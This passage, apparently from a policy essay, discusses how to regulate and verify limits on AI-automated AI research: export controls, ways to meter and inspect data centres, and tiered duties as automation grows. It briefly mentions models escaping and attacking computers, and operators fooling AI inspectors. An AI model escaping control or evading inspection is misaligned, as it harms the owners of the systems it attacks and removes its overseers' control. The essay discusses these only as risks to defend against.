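This argument is much weaker against milder rules. If each new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, a 75-day wait shortens the lead by about 15 days per model, so a 93-day lead would last through six models. If each model doubles the speed of research, the wait shortens the lead by 38 days per model, and the lead is gone by the third. Unfortunately, a waiting period does the most good when models speed up research this much.

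The table may be too pessimistic, partly because rivals learn from the leader. Chinese companies train models on the outputs of American ones, and IFP cites an industry estimate that preventing this would add seven months to the American lead. A rival that learns from the leader will slow down somewhat when the leader does. A rival that matches the leader's benchmark scores would also still have fewer chips, so it would run fewer agents and experiments. The comparisons also leave out the leading companies' unreleased models.

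But theft could end an eight-month lead in a day, and IFP writes that AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights. Open models may also be gaining on closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months on METR's measure of task length, and found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the update to METR's measure suggested that task length was doubling every 3.6 months at the frontier, in which case open models aren't catching up.

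Competition is also a poor reason to accept a danger created by a country's own companies. OpenAI's lead over China didn't help when its models escaped in July. A country can sensibly stop its own companies from losing control of their models, whatever other countries do, as long as the rule doesn't make it lose the lead. Even a short delay has some use if people work on defence in the meantime. In August, IFP expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model as capable as Claude Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which left the United States about four months to prepare for the attacks such a model would make possible.

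### How could one side check the other?

If a limit is meant to last after the leader loses its lead, the other side has to agree to it, and each side will want proof that the other is complying. IFP points out that countries have often refused to sign nuclear agreements they couldn't verify. With today's tools, verifying a limit on AI would take large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres, so an agreement to control the pace of AI development could end up pausing it. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of verification.

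Verification would start with counting chips, since nobody can do frontier research without a lot of them. Chipmakers know their direct customers, and intelligence agencies can follow supply chains. IFP wants the US Commerce Department to compile this information into a registry. It also supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require AI chips to confirm their location without revealing what they are being used for. Neither measure would cover chips that China makes for itself, so other countries would have to rely on intelligence to track those.

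Each side would then declare its data centres, and the other would search for undeclared ones. No agreement between the United States and China requires such declarations. The search is more familiar, because intelligence agencies already track nuclear material to support international inspectors, and satellite images and infrared sensors can help find large computing sites. The declarations would have to include rented computers in other countries. According to IFP, the White House has asserted that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the predecessor of the model in Raschka's comparison, on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

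The next step is to find out what the declared chips are doing. A power meter can help, because thousands of chips work in step during a large pretraining run, making the site's power use rise and fall sharply. Serving customers, known as inference, uses less power and draws it more evenly. IFP reports early evidence that telling the two apart may be trivial when nobody is trying to hide anything. It is an open question whether the method still works when an operator disguises training as inference or tampers with the meter.

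Automated research would be hard to detect from power use even if no one tried to hide it. One experiment of 10^23 FLOP would keep 1,000 of the chips that Meta used for Llama 3.1 busy for about three days. That is 1 percent of the load in a data centre with 100,000 such chips, and hundreds of experiments starting and stopping at different times would be hard to tell apart. Most of the agents' other work is inference, so its power use looks much like that of an ordinary chatbot. A power meter might detect only the large training run at the end of the research.

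Looking inside the computation would reveal more. Some AI chips can already report securely on the code they run, though only in a limited way. Inspectors could also re-run a small random sample of jobs to confirm that they match what the operator declared. If inspectors re-run one job in a thousand, a single forbidden job has a 0.1 percent chance of being selected. With 1,000 forbidden jobs, the chance that at least one is selected rises to 63 percent, by the same arithmetic as for comprehension audits. Sampling therefore makes it easier to catch research made of many small jobs, which is hard to detect with a power meter.

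But the inspector has to recognise a forbidden job. Re-running an agent's work can confirm which model produced a piece of text, but not whether the text was helping to design the next model. Somebody would have to read it to find out, and no company will let a rival government read its research. IFP describes a possible solution. An AI system that both sides trust would read the material, report only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The operator would have a strong incentive to plant text that fooled the AI system, and IFP expects operators to keep looking for ways to evade detection and inspectors to keep having to respond.

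Human inspectors could visit the sites to count machines, check seals on the meters and look for unreported cables, but they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it.

| Step | State of the method | Could it detect automated research? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Partial sales records and intelligence exist; the registry is a proposal | No, but it limits how much research is possible |
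| Declaring data centres | No US–China agreement; intelligence agencies can search for hidden sites | No, but it shows where to look |
| Metering power | Works in early tests without disguise; tamper-resistant systems still need development | Large training runs only |
| Reports from the chips | Limited versions exist | Possibly which code is running, but not why |
| Re-running a sample of jobs | Not mature | Yes, if the operator has misdescribed the jobs |
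| AI inspectors | Not mature | Perhaps, if the operator can't fool them |
| Visiting sites | Possible now, but intrusive | Not without access to the computing records |

These limits should influence what countries agree to. IFP lists some mock agreements for testing verification tools, including a ban on pretraining and a ban on running one particular set of weights. A harder example would allow reinforcement learning only if its aim was to make models safer, which IFP concedes may be impossible to verify even in principle. Anthropic's waiting period and the one in SB 27 also depend on purpose. Such rules can work where a regulator can question staff and read documents. Between rival countries, a complete ban on running the new weights for a fixed time would be much easier to check, but it would also delay safety work. One compromise would be to allow that work only at a declared site with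 inspectors present.

### A plan to build the tools

IFP wants an AI Verification Consortium to turn these ideas into equipment that people can install. Industry and the US government's testing centre would lead it jointly, and philanthropists would help fund it. It would decide which facts about a data centre's work countries need to verify and by when, then fund teams to make that possible.

Those teams need hardware to experiment on. A modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal test cluster tens of millions. The consortium would get equipment from AI and cloud companies and let researchers tamper with it and break it, which no commercial data centre would allow.

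It would also run competitions. In the most ambitious one, each team would get a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt and sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that another team had broken one. This seems a good way to find weaknesses early, though IFP admits that no competition could match the effort a major intelligence service would make against a real treaty.

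The last stage would be a fully verifiable data centre, to show that the parts work together on frontier-scale jobs at a reasonable cost. American intelligence agencies would try to defeat it. IFP would keep this site separate from the one it wants for protecting model weights and other targets of theft, because equipment that lets outsiders verify a computer may also give attackers a way in.

Under the plan, American spies would help test the monitoring equipment, so China would have little reason to trust it. IFP recognises that American involvement could reduce foreign confidence, but considers speed more important. That is reasonable for the early research, much of which China could repeat for itself. It is harder to accept for the final design, because a device that only one side trusts can't support an agreement between the two. It is therefore urgent that the two governments begin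 discussing which methods they would accept, as IFP suggests, and these talks would cost very little.

### Do export controls buy time?

Until such tools exist, IFP proposes to gain time mainly by extending the American lead. The United States and its allies can produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but American developers have access to only about ten times as much. IFP attributes the difference to four leaks: sales that Washington has approved, smuggling, foreign factories making chips for Chinese front companies, and cloud rentals of advanced chips.

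IFP wants Congress to close them and to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. It estimates that America's present tenfold advantage in computing power supports a lead of about eight months, and that an advantage of well over a hundredfold would add several more. With better protection against copying as well, the lead might exceed two years. American companies could then move chips from automated research to safety work without falling behind.

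The government has taken some of these steps. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Nvidia's second-tier H200 is still the best chip China can buy under licence.

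The objection to these controls is that they make an agreement harder to reach. A limit on automated research would require China to stay behind, and a country that believes its rival is deliberately holding it back will suspect that the limit has the same purpose. Controls also interfere with verification. A company using smuggled chips won't want its government to declare them, and chips that China makes for itself don't appear in American sales records. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind.

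IFP replies that a longer lead gives Washington more leverage, and that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else. Amodei also wants to combine coordination on safety with strict export controls. But leverage produces an agreement only if the stronger side will give something up. Washington could, for example, offer to relax particular controls in return for declared data centres and working meters. If it treats the controls as permanent, it may still gain a year or two, but agreeing to a limit would not get China any relief from them.

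Training keeps getting more efficient, so the time gained through controls will eventually run out. Controls are best seen as a way to finish the verification tools and safety research before then.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, 2026, the US and China agreed to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They also set up a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House called the subject "Super Intelligence" and China called it AI. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

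If another group of models escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, a prompt warning through an incident channel would make the victim less likely to mistake the accident for a deliberate attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments should at least agree on a definite trigger, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a computer across the border. Otherwise each will have to decide during an emergency whether to admit an embarrassing failure to its main rival.

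The dialogue is broader but requires little of either side. Bessent said in November that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side has committed to slowing AI development, and President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

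The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in all military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. This is an encouraging precedent because both countries accepted a principle of human control in the field where they compete most directly. The agreement doesn't apply to a laboratory where AI trains its own successor, and Bessent described no way to verify it.

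China supports human control of AI in general, but its position on self-improving AI is less clear. Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reports that Xi said at the September summit that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. But China does not appear to have published a rule aimed at automated research. Its 2023 measures on generative AI exempted developers that don't offer their services to the public, which leaves much the same gap for internal models as most Western laws do. Some Chinese companies have accepted voluntary limits before, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside American ones at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Those commitments would be a natural starting point for the shared guidelines on automated research that IFP wants the dialogue to produce.

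### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes for a wider agreement in 2027, when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. On November 30, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI systems able to build themselves without human control were bringing the world to "a dangerous tipping point". Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for what he calls a Manchester Compact:

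- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail comes closest to a rule on automated research, because people can't step in if they no longer follow the work. But as written, a company could claim to meet it by keeping an off switch. The Compact would need to specify which decisions people must make themselves, and the third guardrail would need to give the experts a right of entry.

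Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. The institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An agreement that only required companies to follow best practice could therefore leave the main danger in place.

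American opposition may be the larger obstacle. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Neither the United States nor China was among the published backers of the leaders' call in September. Britain is nevertheless putting an international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. If the talks fail, Britain could end 2027 without an international agreement or an AI law of its own.

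The Compact might avoid the American objection by using existing institutions. An international network of public AI testing institutes already has ten members, including Britain, the United States and the European Union. IFP wants the network to work with China's equivalent on shared guidelines and verification methods. The G20 could endorse that work without creating a new body, and the G20's involvement would bring in some of the other countries where American and Chinese companies keep their chips.

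## How could the rules be tightened or loosened over ten years?

The rules a government needs in 2036 depend on when AI takes over AI research completely. Forecasts of that date run from 2027 to some time after 2036.

### When might full automation arrive?

IFP cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation at 2028 or earlier. Anthropic's Jack Clark sees a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to create its successor with no human involvement, according to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*. These people know their own laboratories well, but they also have an incentive to impress investors.

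The AI Futures Project, which simulated the effect of waiting periods, explains more of how it reached its forecast. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. This is slightly short of full automation, since people might still contribute something.

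The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments gives the second half of 2027, and extending Anthropic's published automation levels gives late 2027. Staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work suggest mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when limited to simulations that match METR's findings at Anthropic. The agreement among these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because so much of the data comes from one company. The February date also relies on METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, which Tadepalli disputes.

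The group's forecasts have been wrong in both directions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. They later revised that figure to 75 percent. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the forecasts for the full automation of coding more than a year earlier. In August, even under their most aggressive model, the acceleration that they inferred from METR's report three months later had less than a 4 percent chance.

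METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project's model used 33. Changing one of those 33 parameters could move the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. Kwa assumes that the share of research AI can do follows an S-curve, rising fastest around 50 percent and approaching 100 percent without reaching it. Progress along the curve depends on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. As AI takes over more tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so software efficiency improves faster. In the median simulation, AI can do more than 99 percent of the research in 2032.

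A rough calculation gives a similar date. For the start of 2026, Kwa puts annual growth at 2.6-fold for computing power and fivefold for efficiency, or 13-fold combined. At the midpoints of Kwa's ranges, AI could already do about 38 percent of the work, and effective compute would have to grow about two-million-fold before AI could do 99 percent. At 13-fold a year, that would take a little under six years, until late 2031.

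Kwa calls the parameters educated guesses, and nobody can test the model on earlier years because there was too little automation to measure. A date after 2036 would require a stall in progress, a deliberate slowdown, or the combined assumptions that each efficiency gain automates little extra work and that further gains quickly become harder to find.

Other experts are more doubtful that automation would greatly speed up progress. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 percent chance that, in the next few years, six years of progress would be compressed into two. Superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 8 percent. Sixteen of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues raised technical doubts about explosive growth, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve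 itself recursively. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that more automation may be needed just to maintain the current rate of progress.

If full automation arrives at the end of 2028, eight of the ten years from 2027 to 2036 will come after it. Even if it arrives on METR's median date, about four will. Rules written for partial automation would stop working in those years. A threshold on the share of AI-led work is useless once the share is 100 percent, and auditors will have no human researchers to question. Governments will need a second set of rules, covering what AI systems doing research may do without permission and how to check the models they build.

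### Changing a rule without a new statute

A legislature can fix a duty in law and let another body change the numbers. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10^25 FLOP threshold through a delegated act. The change takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months, and either can extend that period to six. The Commission can also update the criteria for designating models that fall below the threshold. The criteria already include a model's autonomy, so the Commission could probably add skill at AI research. It couldn't create a waiting period this way, because EU law reserves the essential parts of a rule for the legislature.

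California's SB 53 gives no agency the power to change its definitions, so any change needs a new bill. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on which models and developers the law should cover.

According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the longest training runs take three months or more. The table allows four months for each new generation of models. This is generous to regulators, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within seven weeks of each other.

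| Route | Example | Time needed | Model generations meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| New EU statute | AI Act, proposed April 2021, in force August 2024 | 39 months | About 10 |
| New California statute | SB 53, introduced January 2025, in force January 2026 | 12 months | 3 |
| Yearly review, then a bill | SB 53's definitions | Up to 12 months for the review, then about 12 for the bill | 3 to 6 |
| Power to amend a threshold | The EU's 10^25 FLOP | 3 to 6 months, plus drafting | 1 or 2, plus drafting |
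| Agency guidance | The Commission's 2025 guidelines, from consultation to publication | 3 months | About 1 |
| Stricter duty already in the law | A second threshold with its own duty | Only the time to measure it | Depends on the measurement |

A fast route may go unused. The Commission has had its power since August 2024 but has been slow to commit to an update.

Even the fast routes for changing the rules could become too slow. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that, if no other bottleneck emerged, AI progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. AI would then make 30 months of progress, at today's pace, during the three months that the EU allows for objections. Only duties already in the law could take effect in time. A former employee of a frontier company told Field and colleagues that a red line was "the dumbest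 possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". An automatic trigger is also trustworthy but can't exercise judgment, so it should bring in a temporary duty that people then review.

A formula is another way to update a rule automatically. Lawmakers could, for example, have a compute threshold double every six months to keep up with the largest models. Over ten years, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rise about a million-fold, to 10^32. If growth in computing power slowed, the threshold would soon exempt every model, so a formula needs an end date.

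Expiry dates force a review, but the result depends on what happens if nobody acts. If Congress remained deadlocked, a restriction that needed renewal would lapse even if the danger had grown. By contrast, the Commission's power to amend thresholds renews automatically after five years unless the Parliament or the member governments object. Reporting duties are cheap enough to continue by default. A waiting period or a cap on computing should expire, but lawmakers could arrange for a shorter wait or a higher cap to take effect automatically when it does.

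A law can also require developers to meet whatever standard an agency currently publishes. If every model passes a test, the agency could then replace it without waiting for legislators to amend the law. But an agency under pressure from industry or politicians could loosen a standard just as quickly, so loosening should be slower than tightening. The law might let an agency tighten a standard immediately for up to 90 days while it examines the evidence, but require it to publish its reasons and hear from outside evaluators before loosening one.

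### A scheme with five tiers

A July 2026 proposal in China's *Economic Observer* sets out in advance which duties apply as AI takes over more of the research. It criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for basing their proposals on models' capabilities and catastrophic risks without breaking up the loop in which AI improves AI.

| Tier | What the AI does | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | None beyond existing law |
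| 2 | Optimises automatically towards a fixed goal | Run in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Proposes hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on access to resources, and compulsory outside testing |
| 4 | Carries out most of the development process | A special licence and continuous audit |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | A ban in principle on unsupervised development; experiments need the highest level of security and a joint international assessment |

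Four "gates" would keep AI from running the whole AI development loop without humans. They would limit AI's permission to modify itself or do original research, control its access to key resources, prevent any one system from handling every stage, including evaluation, and require human approval for every major change. Developers would also have to keep tamper-proof logs, report anomalies promptly, give outside bodies real access to models, name the people responsible and carry liability insurance that matches the tier.

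The evaluation gate is the best idea in the scheme, and it would change what companies do now. Models already grade much of the work that goes into their successors, and a grader may miss faults it shares with the model it grades. A company could reduce this risk by using another developer's model as a second grader, though models trained on similar data may share some faults too.

The boundaries between tiers need more work. AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May, which suggests tier 4, but led only 26 percent of its research and engineering in August, which suggests tier 3. Tier 4 would add a licence and a continuous audit, so the law would have to specify which figure counts. Like a rule on autonomy, tier 2 would cover hobbyists unless it applied only to large developers. The published outline also has no conditions for moving an activity down a tier once it proves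 safe.

### One developer under two forecasts

As an illustration and not a prediction, suppose an invented company, Larkfield, is subject to the five tiers and some of the triggers on autonomy and understanding. In the slow case, which uses the slow end of METR's ranges, AI can do about 40 percent of Larkfield's research in 2027, 80 percent in 2030 and 98 percent in 2035. In the fast case, which follows the AI Futures Project, Larkfield no longer needs its human researchers by the end of 2027.

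| Date and forecast | First trigger | Duty that follows | Evidence that would justify relaxing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, slow | AI leads every task in one line of research for 30 days | An outsider reviews the work before Larkfield uses it in training | A year of reviews finds no serious flaw that staff had missed, so reviewers move to random samples |
| 2027, fast | The same trigger, in February; tiers 4 and 5 follow by December | Outside review, then a licence, then the ban on unsupervised development | None yet, because tests can't reliably tell a sound model from a corrupted one |
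| 2030, slow | AI does most of the development (tier 4) | A licence and continuous audit | For two years, staff catch nearly all planted flaws and can explain their work, so audits become yearly |
| 2030, fast | Nobody at Larkfield can explain a training method that AI devised | Larkfield stops building on it | Staff, with tools that Larkfield's AI didn't build, can explain the method and predict how the resulting models behave |
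| 2035, slow | Larkfield asks to stop having people approve training runs (tier 5) | Refusal, except for experiments under international assessment | Tests pick out secretly corrupted models over several generations |
| 2035, fast, if the ban has eased | A training run exceeds the computing limit in Larkfield's licence | A pause and a new assessment | Several larger runs, each approved separately, produce models that behave as outside testers predicted |

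The same trigger fires first in 2027 under both forecasts, so lawmakers can choose the first duty without knowing which forecast is right. They must still decide how soon the later duties should be ready. In the fast case, Larkfield goes from the first trigger to full automation in ten months, less time than California took to pass SB 53 and bring it into force, so Tiers 4 and 5 would have to be in the law before the first trigger fired.

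The fast case also leaves no time for two clean years of audits. Regulators would need evidence that they could collect in weeks. For example, testers could secretly corrupt 60 copies of a model and mix them with sound ones. If a test really missed 5 percent of corrupted models, the chance that it would catch all 60 is:

0.95^60 ≈ 5 percent

A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the test misses fewer than one in twenty corrupted models, provided it didn't also flag many of the sound ones. That evidence would apply only to the kinds of corruption the testers had thought of, and they would have to repeat the test for each new generation of models.

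### Act early or wait?

Ziosi and colleagues call the choice an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because it makes companies produce evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. That works well if there is time to pass those laws, but if the companies' forecasts are right, there may be time for only one or two.

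The case for waiting is that nobody knows enough to write good rules yet. One researcher told Field and colleagues, "Fixed red lines are too rigid for a technology that's changing this fast." IFP takes this seriously and doesn't argue that automation already justifies moving resources away from it. It offers five criteria for measures worth taking now. A measure should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
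2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible, and ideally speed it up
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

Reporting on human oversight does well on all five tests. So does a rule that a named person must approve each large training run, which adds little burden while people still make those decisions. A waiting period in one country passes the second test, because companies can go on selling their models, but does worse on the fourth the longer it lasts. A ban on all automated research fails the third and fourth. The licence in tier 4 does worst on the fifth, since established companies could use licensing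 to keep out new ones.

The weakness of the criteria is that they focus on the burdens of acting and ignore the harm of acting too late. Applied strictly, they would favour reports and research over any limit on automation, even one that a government might need at a few weeks' notice. Passing the limit now but leaving it dormant until a trigger is met would solve much of this problem. If full automation never comes, a dormant limit imposes almost no burden, so it meets the third criterion. But passing it now means choosing a duty before the evidence is available, so the power to amend it matters.

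Governments could also use some evidence to decide which duties to relax. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses a number called *r*, the returns to research effort, to estimate what happens after full automation. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because AI researchers improve their successors faster than new ideas become harder to find, and fades if *r* is below 1. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9, with a lot of uncertainty. A better estimate would need figures on how companies divide their research spending between staff, computing for experiments and computing to run AI researchers, which a government could collect in confidence. If *r* turned out to be well below 1, waiting periods and caps on computing would be much harder to justify. The rules on human approval and understanding should stay,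 because a company can lose track of its own research even when progress is slow.
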